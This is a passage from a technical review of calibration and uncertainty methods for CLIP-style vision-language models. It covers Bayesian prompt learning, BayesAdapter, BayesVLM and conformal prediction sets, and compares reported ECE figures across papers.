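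Sampling adds little time when there are few classes. On EuroSAT, inference took 0.02 seconds with one sample, 0.04 with 20 and 0.13 with 80. But the prompt depends on the image, so the text encoder has to process every class name again for each sample and image. With 1,000 classes and 20 samples, that is 20,000 texts per image. A version whose distribution doesn't depend on the image could reuse its text embeddings.

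### Newer Bayesian prompts

A single normal distribution can describe only one cluster of good prompts. *ReBaPL* (Bendou, Ezzahir and colleagues, 2025) searches for several clusters with a sampling method, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method gives the prompts momentum and adds random noise to their updates in some phases of training, so that they move among good solutions instead of settling on one. ReBaPL also pushes new prompts away from those found in the previous training cycle if the two produce similar image features. At test time, it averages the probabilities from all the saved prompts.

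The table gives average accuracy over the 11 datasets, in percent. The ProDA figure comes from a reimplementation by Derakhshani and colleagues. APP, the method from *Make Prompts Adaptable* (2024), keeps a set of interacting prompts and uses a data-dependent prior.

| Method | Base classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| APP | 83.0 | 65.8 |
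| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 |
| ProDA | – | 72.3 |
| Bayesian prompt learning | – | 74.9 |
| MaPLe | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| MaPLe with ReBaPL | 83.3 | 76.1 |
| MMRL | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| MMRL with ReBaPL | 85.7 | 77.4 |

APP's accuracy on novel classes is closer to CoOp's than to zero-shot CLIP's, so a Bayesian method does not necessarily protect novel classes. One reason may be that the training data shape APP's prior, which therefore does little to keep prompts near those that work for other classes. *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Ko and Park, 2025) instead centres a prior over the logits on the pre-trained model. This should have much the same effect as the penalties in KgCoOp and PromptSRC, including their tendency to leave the model underconfident on base classes.

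ReBaPL adds about one point of accuracy on novel classes, though with MMRL more than half of that gain comes from EuroSAT. Bendou and colleagues criticise MaPLe and MMRL for ignoring predictive uncertainty, but they report only accuracy for ReBaPL. MaPLe is overconfident on novel classes and underconfident on base classes, so ReBaPL would probably improve its calibration on novel classes and worsen it on base classes. Computation also grows with the number of saved prompts, because MaPLe's prompts change the image encoder and each one needs its own pass over the image.

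Some methods described as probabilistic do no averaging at test time. *ProCAP* (2026) trains prompts with random noise around learned means, then predicts with the means alone. It presents the noise as regularisation, not as a full estimate of predictive uncertainty. *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2025) learns a distribution over prompt templates but uses a single template at test time. *VaMP* (Cheng and Han, 2025) still samples, drawing a separate prompt for each image from a learned posterior.

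### Ensembles of hand-written prompts

The simplest ensemble combines prompt templates and needs no training. CLIP's developers combined 80 hand-written templates for ImageNet, such as "a photo of a small {class}" and "a photo of a large {class}". Combining templates should make calibration depend less on any one of them. *SoC* finds that ECE varies considerably across 18 templates on two datasets, even after test-time tuning.

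An ensemble of templates can be worse calibrated than a single template. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, averaging the logits of four templates gave zero-shot CLIP a higher ECE than any of three single prompts. Averaging logits hides most of the disagreement between the templates, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging probabilities.

Tuning an ensemble of prompts has also given mixed results. Derakhshani and colleagues trained several CoCoOp prompts together, starting from CLIP's templates, and averaged their text embeddings. Novel-class accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.6% on FGVCAircraft but fell from 56.0% to 52.2% on DTD. They suggest that the prompts come to conflict without a term that keeps them complementary.

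*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) keeps the 80 templates but learns a separate set of weights for each class. For "black-footed ferret", the template containing "my" received 51% of the weight, apparently because most of the images look like pet photos. An ensemble weighted this unevenly is close to a single prompt, so it averages over less disagreement between templates.

### BayesAdapter

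BayesAdapter applies variational inference to a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues start from CLAP, whose loss penalises each class's weights $w_c$ for moving away from the text embedding $t_c$. They show that minimising this loss finds the single most probable set of weights in a model with the prior

$$w_c\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(t_c,\ \sigma_0^2 I\bigr).$$

A penalty of $\lambda_c\|w_c-t_c\|^2$ corresponds to a prior variance of $1/(2\lambda_c)$. They print $2/\lambda_c$, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.

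BayesAdapter learns a distribution over the weights instead of one best estimate. Each class gets a mean vector and a single variance, and training minimises

$$\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{q(W)}\bigl[\text{cross-entropy}_n\bigr]+\text{KL}\bigl(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\bigr).$$

BayesAdapter classifies an image by drawing several sets of weights and averaging the resulting probabilities. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every coordinate. With image embeddings of length one and a logit scale of 100, this gives each logit a standard deviation of 1 across draws before training.

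Averaged over the 11 datasets and 1 to 32 images per class, BayesAdapter had an ECE of 4.15% with ResNet-50, compared with 6.59% for CLAP. Its accuracy was 0.7 points lower than CLAP's. CrossModal, which uses no Bayesian inference, came close to BayesAdapter with an ECE of 4.61%. With ViT-B/16, BayesAdapter and CrossModal had practically equal ECE.

BayesAdapter must be better calibrated than CLAP because it is more confident. CLAP is underconfident, so disagreement lowering confidence can't explain the improvement. If nearly all of CLAP's error with ResNet-50 is underconfidence, its mean confidence is about 64%, while BayesAdapter's is at least 65%. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues suggest that a full distribution can offset the pull towards the zero-shot embeddings. But BayesAdapter also introduces the KL term gradually during training and uses the same prior width for every class, whereas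 CLAP's penalty varies by class. Isolating the effect of Bayesian inference would require training a single best estimate with BayesAdapter's prior and schedule.

The results depend on the prior, but mainly when it is very narrow:

| Prior standard deviation | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 58.7 | 4.55 |
| 0.001 | 66.6 | 4.71 |
| 0.01 | 69.4 | 4.17 |
| 0.1 | 69.1 | 4.37 |
| 1.0 | 68.7 | 4.79 |

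These are percentages with ResNet-50. At 0.0001, accuracy is the same as zero-shot CLIP's, so the adapter has learned almost nothing.

BayesAdapter needs little more computation than CLAP. Training on Caltech101 with 16 images per class took 27 seconds instead of 21, and drawing new weights at test time doesn't require running the encoders again. BayesAdapter needs data to estimate the variances, however, and Morales-Álvarez and colleagues name training on one image per class as its main weakness. With 32 images per class, it was the best adapter in both accuracy and calibration.

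### Selective classification

In selective classification, a model classifies only the images on which its confidence is high, and someone else handles the rest. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues accept every prediction above a chosen confidence, such as 99%, and call the adapter reliable if at least that percentage of the accepted predictions are correct. The best reliable adapter is the one with the highest coverage, which they define as the share of images accepted. Coverage has a different meaning for prediction sets.

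The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, in percent.

| Adapter | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | ECE, ViT-B/16 | Accepted at 99%, ViT-B/16 | Accepted at 99%, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossModal | 75.9 | 3.89 | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| LP++ | 76.0 | 8.35 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| TaskRes | 76.9 | 4.48 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| CLAP | 77.0 | 5.35 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| BayesAdapter | 76.4 | 3.84 | 21.9 | 13.4 |

An adapter's accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful its confidence is. CLAP is the most accurate of the five but accepts fewer images than CrossModal, which is the least accurate. LP++ has almost the same accuracy as CrossModal but accepts about a third as many images. Both versions of Tip-Adapter and the plain linear classifier are unreliable at 99% with either encoder, since too many of their most confident predictions are wrong.

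On EuroSAT with four images per class, CLAP and LP++ had no predictions above 99% confidence. BayesAdapter had that level of confidence on 10.5% of the images, and more than 99% of those predictions were right. With ResNet-50, 61% of classes had at least one BayesAdapter prediction above 99% confidence, compared with 39% for CLAP.

A fixed confidence threshold tests calibration as well as the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. An underconfident adapter may rank its predictions well and still have few above 99%. Dividing CLAP's logits by a temperature below 1 would raise all its confidences and might close much of the gap. Choosing each adapter's threshold so that 99% of its accepted predictions are right would test the ranking more fairly.

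The size of BayesAdapter's advantage with ResNet-50 is also uncertain. In the experiments on its settings, the same configuration accepts 9.2% of images at 99% instead of 13.4%, which would put it behind CrossModal. Accuracy and ECE are nearly unchanged.

All these tests use new images of classes seen in training. BayesAdapter learns separate weights for each class, so for a novel class it has only the prior, which is centred on the zero-shot text embedding. It is an open question whether its uncertainty would still be useful on sketches or other shifted images.

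### BayesVLM's distribution over embeddings

BayesVLM adds uncertainty estimates to a trained model without retraining it. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the last layer of each encoder, a matrix that projects the encoder's features into the space shared by images and text. The rest of both encoders stays fixed.

The method uses a Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where changing the weights makes little difference. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\lambda$ the strength of the prior, the covariance is

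$$\Sigma=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The prior comes from weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights during pre-training. The full matrix $H$ would be too large to compute, so Baumann and colleagues approximate it with two smaller matrices. $A$ summarises which features the encoder produces on pre-training data, and $B$ summarises how sensitive the loss is to changes in the embeddings. Baumann and colleagues also treat the image and text projections as independent, although contrastive training makes them depend on each other.

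For an image with encoder features $\phi$, the embedding then has a normal distribution with covariance

$$\text{Cov}(v)=\bigl(\phi^\top\tilde{A}^{-1}\phi\bigr)\,\tilde{B}^{-1}.$$

The tildes mark versions of $A$ and $B$ that include the prior. The number in brackets is large when the features point in a direction that was rare in the pre-training data, so unusual images get more uncertain embeddings.

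Next, BayesVLM works out what this uncertainty does to the cosine similarity. If coordinate $i$ of the image embedding has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and coordinate $i$ of the text embedding has mean $\nu_i$ and variance $\rho_i^2$, the expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\nu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\nu_i^2+\rho_i^2)}}.$$

The variances appear only in the denominator, so uncertainty shrinks the similarity. The first square root is the same for every class and acts like a per-image temperature. If an image's total variance is 10% of the squared length of its mean, all its logits shrink by about 5%. The second square root differs between classes, so it can change the prediction.

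A second formula gives the variance of the similarity, which lowers confidence further. With two classes whose logit gap has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average probability of the leading class is close to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}}.$$

A gap of 3 gives 95% confidence without uncertainty, 93% with $s=1$ and 80% with $s=3$. These formulas replace sampling, so the model processes each image only once.

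### BayesVLM against simpler corrections

Baumann and colleagues tested BayesVLM without adaptation on seven datasets, using OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with a ViT-B/32 encoder. They compared it with temperature scaling and with test-time augmentation, which combines predictions for many distorted views of an image. The table gives ECE in percent, except for the last row, which gives the average negative log-likelihood, or log loss.

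| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Test-time augmentation | BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 9.63 | 4.22 |
| Food101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 4.18 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 5.27 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| UCF101 | 11.52 | 3.61 | 11.75 | 3.57 |
| SUN397 | 8.71 | 2.67 | 9.92 | 2.06 |
| Average ECE | 6.24 | 3.75 | 6.52 | 2.28 |
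| Average log loss | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on every dataset, and its accuracy was almost the same as the original model's. Test-time augmentation raised the average ECE slightly, so combining many predictions doesn't guarantee better calibration.

BayesVLM only ties with temperature scaling in log loss, which depends both on calibration and on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. If its uncertainty about individual images identified many errors that a single temperature misses, BayesVLM should have had a clear advantage in log loss too. Much of its lower ECE may therefore come from a better overall level of confidence on each dataset.

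The comparison is fair in its use of labels, because Baumann and colleagues used the same labelled ImageNet images to fit the temperature and to choose how much weight the pre-training data gets in BayesVLM's posterior. That weight controls how wide the posterior is, so BayesVLM requires labels too, though not from the task itself.

BayesVLM adds less than 5% to running time, while test-time augmentation needs about 80 times as much computation. $A$ and $B$ need to be estimated only once, using about 327,000 image-text pairs from the pre-training data. When Baumann and colleagues used a different public dataset instead, average ECE stayed at 2.3%, although it rose from 2.06% to 3.89% on SUN397.

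These results are more relevant to new classes and shifted images than BayesAdapter's, because the only labels used came from ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows some ImageNet classes in other styles, ECE fell by about two thirds. But the test does not measure the overconfidence that task training causes. BayesVLM's matrices describe the pre-trained model, and after prompt learning or full fine-tuning, embeddings can have errors that those matrices don't reflect.

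An experiment on choosing training images comes closest to that case. Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned the projection layers on small sets of labelled images, updating the posterior as they went. Choosing images by BayesVLM's uncertainty consistently gave a lower log loss than choosing by the entropy of the predictions, even when both methods chose from training images similar to the test images. In some domains accuracy was about the same, so the lower loss there came from better probabilities. They did not report ECE after fine-tuning or test the tuned model on classes left out of training.

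## Conformal prediction sets for zero-shot and adapted models

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, called a prediction set, instead of one label with a confidence. If a user asks for 90% coverage, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, however badly calibrated the model is. This guarantee requires labelled images from the same source as the images to be classified, so it doesn't extend to images from a shifted distribution or to new classes.

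### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier but needs labelled calibration images that were not used in training. For each calibration image, it computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the true label fits the model's output badly. The simplest score is one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. The method uses these scores to set a threshold. For a new image, it returns every label whose score doesn't exceed that threshold.

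With $n$ calibration images and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. For 99 images and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.92, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 8%. If CLIP gives a new photograph 60% for heron, 25% for egret, 9% for stork and 6% for crane, the set is heron, egret and stork.

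The new image's true label has a score too, although the user can't see it. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 scores. The true label enters the set when its score takes one of the first 90 places, which happens 90% of the time. In general,

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

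where $C(X)$ is the prediction set for image $X$ and $Y$ is its true label. The argument assumes that the calibration and test images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. It assumes nothing about the model. Random scores would also reach 90% coverage, but the sets would hold about 90% of all the labels.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over test images. With 99 calibration images, coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for 90% and gets about 85%. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation is about 1 point. With fewer than nine images, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the prediction set must include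 every label.

### LAC, APS and RAPS

Most studies of CLIP compare three scores. LAC (least ambiguous classifier) is the simple one above, $1-p_y$ for a label $y$. APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above $y$, plus a random part of $y$'s own probability:

$$S_{\text{APS}}(y)=\sum_{k:\,p_k>p_y}p_k+u\,p_y,\qquad u\in[0,1].$$

For the heron photograph with $u=0.5$, the four scores are 0.30, 0.725, 0.895 and 0.97. APS tends to give longer lists for uncertain images, since it takes more labels to reach a given total. RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking:

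$$S_{\text{RAPS}}(y)=S_{\text{APS}}(y)+\lambda\max(0,\,o_y-k_0),$$

where $o_y$ is the label's rank. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $k_0=2$, the stork in third place gets an extra 0.1.

All three scores have the same guarantee but produce quite different sets. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features for ImageNet. Overall coverage was 90% with each score, but the sets averaged 3.0 labels with LAC, 3.7 with RAPS and 9.5 with APS. For the worst-covered of the 1,000 classes, coverage was 43% with LAC, 42% with RAPS and 56% with APS.

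### What miscalibration costs

Conformal prediction takes its threshold from observed scores, so the threshold adjusts to a model that is too confident overall. With two classes and the LAC score, a label's probability at every temperature is an increasing function of the difference between its logit and the other label's. Changing the temperature therefore preserves the order of the scores and leaves the prediction sets unchanged.

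Uneven miscalibration can make coverage differ between classes. If a model is much more overconfident on half of the classes than on the other half, prediction sets built with a single threshold might contain the true label for 98% of the images in the easier classes and 82% in the harder ones. The guarantee still holds because average coverage is 90%. Uneven confidence can also make the sets larger. When the model gives the true label a tiny probability on some images, the threshold has to rise, which lets extra labels into the sets for other images.

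A label can also enter the prediction set because one wording of the prompt favoured it by chance. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) build a conformal score from how much a label's score varies between prompts or between samples from a Bayesian posterior. In tests that included CLIP, this made the sets smaller at the same coverage when the variation was informative.

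### Prediction sets after few-shot adaptation

Fillioux and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP with two adapters and two prompt-learning methods, each trained on 16 images per class, and calibrated on separate labelled images. The table gives results for 90% coverage with a ViT-B encoder. The class gap is the absolute difference between each class's coverage and 90%, averaged over classes, in percentage points. The first four columns of figures are averages over the 11 standard datasets, and the last two are over the four shifted ImageNet datasets for models trained on ImageNet.

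| Method | Labels, LAC | Labels, APS | Class gap, LAC | Class gap, APS | Labels, LAC, shifted | Labels, APS, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 5.29 | 6.98 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 7.68 | 19.22 |
| ZS-LP | 2.09 | 3.43 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 8.34 | 18.51 |
| CLAP | 2.13 | 3.52 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 7.55 | 17.41 |
| CoOp | 2.07 | 2.87 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 7.86 | 16.35 |
| KgCoOp | 2.10 | 3.11 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 7.54 | 16.68 |

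On the training domain, all four adaptation methods cut the average set size by about half or more and make coverage more even across classes. Fillioux and colleagues write at one point that adaptation increases the coverage gap, but their table shows a decrease for all four methods. The aircraft, textures and flowers datasets account for about 80% of CoOp's reduction in set size with LAC. On flowers, the average set size falls from 9.3 labels to 0.9.

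An average set size below one means that some sets are empty. This happens when a model is right more than 90% of the time, because LAC then has to leave out some correct top labels to bring coverage down to the target. On Caltech101, where zero-shot CLIP is already that accurate, adaptation widened the class gap with LAC from 13.6 points to about 15.

Fillioux and colleagues connect the shorter sets with overconfidence, since adapted models concentrate their probability on fewer labels. Overconfidence can't explain most of the reduction with LAC, because LAC's sets hardly change when all the probabilities become sharper. Higher accuracy is a better explanation. On the shifted datasets, where adaptation changes accuracy much less, LAC's sets stay about the same size and only APS's consistently get shorter, as would happen if the probabilities became sharper.

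The class gap changes by at most 0.3 points on the shifted datasets, but small test sets make this hard to interpret. ImageNet-V2 has ten images per class. If half of them are used for calibration, a model with exactly 90% coverage in every class would show a gap of about 12 points by chance, and the measured gaps are between 12 and 13.

### Better calibration, longer sets

Temperature scaling tends to enlarge APS sets. Fillioux and colleagues divided the logits of their ImageNet classifiers by 1.1. For CLIP, this lowered ECE from 2.70% to 1.63%, but the average APS set grew from 9.5 labels to 11.1. LAC sets stayed at 3.0 labels, and RAPS sets shrank from 3.7 to 3.5. With APS, coverage of the worst-covered class rose by about one percentage point. For DINOv2-B, an image model trained without text, APS sets grew from 7.5 labels to 10.5.

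APS reacts this way because a higher temperature moves probability from the top few labels to the hundreds at the bottom, so APS has to add up more labels to reach the threshold. LAC scores each label separately, so the number of labels ranked above it has no effect.

Histogram binning had a far worse effect, raising CLIP's average set size from 3 labels to 148 with LAC and from 9.5 to 337 with APS. Fillioux and colleagues used 100 bins, so most of the 1,000 classes probably fell into the lowest bin and received the same probability, which would make it impossible to rank them against each other.

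### Why calibration images can't also train the adapter

If someone uses the same 16 labelled images per class to train an adapter and to calibrate the prediction sets, the calibration images are no longer exchangeable with new ones. Training raises the probabilities of the correct labels on those images, so their scores are lower than the scores of new images. This makes the threshold too low and the sets too small. If the adapter memorised its training images, their scores would be near zero, and a label for a new image would enter the set only if the model was nearly certain of it.

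Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, adapt CLIP's outputs without fitting them to individual labels. Their method, Conf-OT, processes the calibration and test images together. It uses optimal transport, which finds the best way to match two distributions under fixed totals. Let $S$ be the table of zero-shot logits, with a row for each class and a column for each image. Conf-OT looks for a table of weights $Q$ that maximises

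$$\text{tr}(Q^\top S)+\varepsilon H(Q),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Every image must receive the same total weight, and every class must receive a share equal to its frequency among the calibration labels.

The solution starts from the exponentials of the logits, then alternately rescales the rows to match the class shares and the columns to match the image totals. Three rounds are enough. Conf-OT finally makes each image's weights sum to one, which cancels the column factors. The result is an ordinary softmax with one extra factor per class:

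$$p_k=\frac{r_k\,e^{l_k}}{\sum_j r_j\,e^{l_j}}.$$

For example, if CLIP labels too many satellite images as forest, the factor $r_k$ for forest falls below the others, which lowers the probability of forest on every image.

The table gives averages over 15 datasets with ViT-B/16 at 90% coverage. Half of each test set served for calibration.

| Score | Average set size | Class gap |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 5.52 → 4.40 | 10.4 → 9.5 |
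| APS | 9.87 → 7.64 | 8.4 → 7.4 |
| RAPS | 8.12 → 6.68 | 8.5 → 7.5 |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90%, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. Most of the reduction in LAC's set size comes from the class frequencies. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues assumed equal frequencies, LAC's sets shrank only to 5.32 labels. The frequencies also carry some information from the calibration labels, so Conf-OT doesn't treat calibration and test images exactly alike. The measured coverage suggests that this has little effect when the calibration set is large.

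Higher accuracy doesn't always make the sets smaller. TIM, which also adapts to unlabelled images, partly by lowering the entropy of predictions, raised accuracy by 0.9 points, but its average LAC set grew from 5.5 labels to 8.3. Entropy minimisation makes CLIP overconfident in test-time prompt tuning, and it may make confidence more uneven here.

Conf-OT adds about a second of computation for all of ImageNet, without a GPU. It needs several test images at once, but batches of 8 or 16 are enough.

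### Full conformal adaptation and medical models

Full conformal prediction allows training on the calibration labels because it also trains on the test image. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) applies it to few-shot adapters. For each candidate label, the method adds the test image to the training set with that label, trains the adapter on all the images, and computes all the scores. It keeps the label if the test image's score is within the threshold set by the other images' scores. When the candidate is the true label, the adapter has trained on the test image in the same way as on the others, so the scores are exchangeable.

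This requires one training run per class for every test image. With gradient descent and 16 classes, each image takes at least 2.8 seconds. The paper therefore replaces training with a formula:

$$w_c=t_c+\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}v_i.$$

Each class's weights are its text embedding $t_c$ plus the embeddings $v_i$ of its training images. The text counts as much as one image, so its influence falls as the number of images grows. The time drops to about 30 milliseconds per image.

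Two other methods adapt medical models without training on the calibration labels. *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) proposes SCA-T, which lowers the entropy of the predictions on calibration and test images together while keeping the predicted class frequencies close to the known ones. *LATA* (Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) smooths the zero-shot probabilities so that similar images get similar predictions. It also adjusts the scores with a separate model that predicts CLIP-style errors. That model must be trained on labelled data from elsewhere.

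Bozorgtabar and colleagues compare these methods on nine tasks with tissue, retina and chest X-ray images. The table shows LAC results for a coverage target of 90%, with 16 calibration images per class.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, split conformal | 50.2 | 89.0 | 3.99 | 10.0 |
| Adapter trained on calibration images | 67.1 | 84.2 | 2.40 | 11.2 |
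| Full conformal adaptation | 67.1 | 89.6 | 2.91 | 8.4 |
| Conf-OT | 53.1 | 89.9 | 3.18 | 9.1 |
| SCA-T | 55.2 | 89.8 | 3.30 | 7.5 |
| LATA | 57.0 | 90.0 | 3.07 | 6.4 |

Using the calibration images twice gives the shortest sets, but they miss the true label 15.8% of the time instead of 10%. Full conformal adaptation keeps all the accuracy gain and shortens the sets by 27%. LATA's sets are nearly as short, even though its top prediction is right much less often. Most of LATA's improvement comes from the smoothing, which gives sets averaging 3.14 labels without the error-predicting model.

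The rows appear to combine runs with differently sampled calibration images. The SCA-T paper reports a class gap of 8.9 points for the zero-shot model, so SCA-T's own improvement is closer to 1.5 points than to 2.5.

An adaptation method can lose coverage even if it doesn't use the calibration labels. TransCLIP, another method that adapts to unlabelled images, produced sets of only 2.2 labels on the same medical tasks, but coverage fell to 72.6%. The Conf-OT paper suggests that TransCLIP's smoothing between neighbouring images may be the cause. LATA also smooths between neighbours and keeps its coverage, so the cause must be something more specific than smoothing itself.

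The sets can show where a diagnosis is uncertain. For prostate tissue, 80% of LATA's sets for the most severe grade contain a single label, while most sets for the two middle grades, on which pathologists also often disagree, contain two labels.

Full conformal adaptation becomes slow with many classes, since ImageNet would need 1,000 fits per image. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu first use zero-shot CLIP to discard unlikely labels, then run the full method only on the rest. The total error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the two steps, so if the first step loses the true label at most 0.5% of the time and the second at most 9.5%, coverage is at least 90%. With a classifier that updates quickly when one image is added, this takes about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet image. One stabilising term in that classifier is still computed from the calibration images alone, so the symmetry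 required for the coverage guarantee holds only approximately.

### Shifted images and new classes

The coverage guarantee no longer applies under covariate shift, because the test images come from a different distribution than the calibration images. Coverage may stay near the target or fall far below it. Fillioux and colleagues calibrated linear classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on the shifted datasets. The table gives CLIP's coverage in percent, with the average number of labels per prediction set in brackets.

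| Test images | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0 (3.0) | 90.1 (9.5) | 90.0 (3.7) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.7 (2.9) | 86.4 (6.8) | 88.2 (3.6) |
| ImageNet-R | 89.3 (3.4) | 93.0 (11.9) | 89.0 (4.1) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 87.7 (3.2) | 90.0 (13.0) | 87.8 (4.0) |
| ImageNet-A | 64.8 (6.8) | 91.2 (39.4) | 62.4 (6.5) |

On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, LAC and RAPS miss the true label more than a third of the time. APS reaches its target coverage there, but it returns 39 labels on average and still has no coverage for at least one class. Fillioux and colleagues recommend APS for its robustness, but it has the lowest coverage of the three on ImageNet-V2. APS does well under shift only if the model spreads its probability over more classes on images that are difficult for it, which an overconfident model may not do.

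The drop may be larger in practice, because the classifiers may also have trained on images from the shifted datasets. The paper is unclear on this point. Such training would explain why LAC reached 87.7% coverage on sketches with sets averaging only 3.2 labels, when zero-shot CLIP's sets in the few-shot comparison averaged 14.7.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) finds that some classes receive almost no coverage with zero-shot CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, even when the average looks acceptable. The paper's tests on the original images did not identify those classes in advance.

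The coverage guarantee also fails on new classes, and CoOp's overconfidence makes this worse. Suppose calibration on the base classes of DTD sets LAC's cut-off at a probability of 20%. On the novel textures, CoOp is right less than half the time when its confidence is between 80% and 90%. No other label can reach 20% on those images, so each prediction set contains only the top label, and coverage on these images is below 50%. If the true class isn't among the candidate labels, no prediction set can contain it.

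Recalibrating on labelled images from the new classes or domain restores the coverage guarantee. At an error rate of 10%, nine images are enough in principle, but coverage would then vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

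## Where the studies agree and where they conflict

Four papers measure calibration after prompt learning with the same image encoder and nearly the same datasets. All four find CoOp badly calibrated on novel classes, with average ECEs of 13.84%, 14.58%, 12.45% and 12.63%. They disagree on base classes, where they report average ECEs of 2.95%, 3.07%, 6.35% and 6.82%, in the same order. On these classes, CoOp is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP in the first two papers and clearly worse in the last two.

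These four measurements are not independent. The first two come from papers with two authors in common, Wang and colleagues (2024) and Wang, Li and Wei (2025). The other two are a single set of results. The CoOp figures in Ahamed and colleagues match those in Sharifdeen and colleagues to two decimals on every dataset, and the averages differ only because one excludes ImageNet.

Some of the agreement between the 2024 and 2026 papers is suspect. Both report a novel-class ECE for CoOp of 10.69% on ImageNet and 13.70% on SUN397, but its accuracy on SUN397 is 63.7% in the 2024 paper and 70.8% in the 2026 paper. Separately trained models are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both datasets, so some values were probably copied.

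### The same methods, measured twice

The table compares the 2024 and 2026 ECE figures, in percent, on the ten datasets other than ImageNet. The 2024 averages are recomputed from the results for each dataset.

| Method | Base, 2024 | Base, 2026 | Novel, 2024 | Novel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.08 | 6.82 | 14.15 | 12.63 |
| CoCoOp | 3.82 | 4.52 | 6.76 | 5.55 |
| MaPLe | 2.81 | 3.29 | 6.11 | 6.18 |
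| KgCoOp | 6.15 | 6.37 | 4.62 | 3.90 |
| ProDA | 5.14 | 4.02 | 4.54 | 9.03 |
| ProGrad | 6.09 | 5.15 | 4.47 | 4.52 |
| PromptSRC | 3.94 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 4.57 |

In 12 of the 14 pairs, the two values differ by no more than about 1.5 points. The exceptions are CoOp on base classes and ProDA on novel classes, and leaving out ImageNet doesn't explain either difference.

More than half of the CoOp gap comes from FGVCAircraft, where base-class ECE is 5.56% in the 2024 paper and 25.70% in the 2026 paper. DTD and SUN397 account for another quarter. The difference in training settings could be responsible. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002 and batches of 32 images, while Sharifdeen and colleagues used 0.005 and batches of 8. For the same number of passes over the data, the second setup takes four times as many steps, each at 2.5 times the learning rate, which could well make a prompt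 overconfident.

But the settings can't fully explain the difference. Sharifdeen and colleagues also trained CoOp with two less accurate encoders, and its base-class ECE on the aircraft dataset was only 2.62% with ResNet-50 and 3.12% with ViT-B/32. On Flowers102, both models reached about 95% accuracy, while ViT-B/16, which should be more accurate, reached 90.0%. The same paper's temperature-scaling row, which must come from another CoOp model, gives 97.7%. Something probably went wrong in the ViT-B/16 runs. With the other two encoders, CoOp's average base-class ECE is 4.04% and 3.15%, so the 2024 results, in which CoOp is fairly well calibrated, are more believable.

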